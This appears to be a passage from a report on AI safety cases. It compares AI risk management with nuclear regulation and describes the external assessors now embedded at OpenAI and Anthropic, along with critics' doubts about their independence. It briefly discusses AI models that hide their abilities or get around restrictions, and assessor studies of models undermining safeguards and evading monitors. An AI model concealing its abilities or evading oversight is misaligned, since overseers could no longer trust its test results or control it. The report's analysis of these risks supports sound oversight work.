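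Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning successful AI safety arguments into fixed standards, because the method is meant to let developers make an argument that suits their system. This is a good reason not to prescribe the argument, but a weaker one for leaving the criterion open, because developers could still choose how to show that they meet a fixed criterion.

### Where the comparison with reactors misleads

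Some of the difficulty comes from the technology itself. OpenAI accepts that AI safety cases may be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Stelling and colleagues give four further reasons why established risk management may not be enough for AI:

- Older industries improved by learning from accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible or global.
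- A model's abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before safeguards are ready.
- A capable model might hide its abilities or get around restrictions. A reactor does not try to defeat its containment.
- The expected rewards of advanced AI put developers under strong pressure to move fast.

The NRC's limits on small increases in risk make sense because the plant already has a licence, a known design and decades of data behind its risk estimate. If a regulator applied the same numbers to AI, they would look equally precise without having the same support, which could create false confidence.

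These differences are mainly a reason not to borrow the numbers. They matter less for independent review, a named decision-maker and a record of unresolved hazards, which do not depend on reactor physics. The scores from Stelling and colleagues fit this distinction, since a company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that governance can follow established precedents, while some methods of risk analysis for AI are still being developed.

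The third difference also supports some of the reactor rules. If a model might conceal its abilities, its test results could be too favourable, so a developer has more reason to demand a safety margin and independent layers of protection.

### What the outside assessors will check

Companies judge their own models against criteria they chose, so outside checks are important. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Sam Altman had already pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

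On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's terms for all four.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent and limits |
|---|---|---|
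| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine safeguards, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Six people for four months; restricted access to staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | One training run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
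| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These studies could provide some of the missing evidence about layers. For instance, if Apollo finds that monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's safety case would have to rely more on containment.

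Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

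Critics say the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

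Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. Goodfire's independence is particularly open to doubt because OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by thezvi.

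Anthropic has gone further with one assessor, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed.

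Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a third arrangement, under which Accenture will test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. With that much at stake in the partnership, Accenture may find it harder to publish an unwelcome result.

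According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four studies checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest in a follow-up planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform decisions to release a model. METR's work at Anthropic can already cover the company's practices as well as its models. METR could therefore report that a "very low" risk rating is unjustified, but it cannot report that the risk exceeds a numerical limit until Anthropic adopts such a limit.
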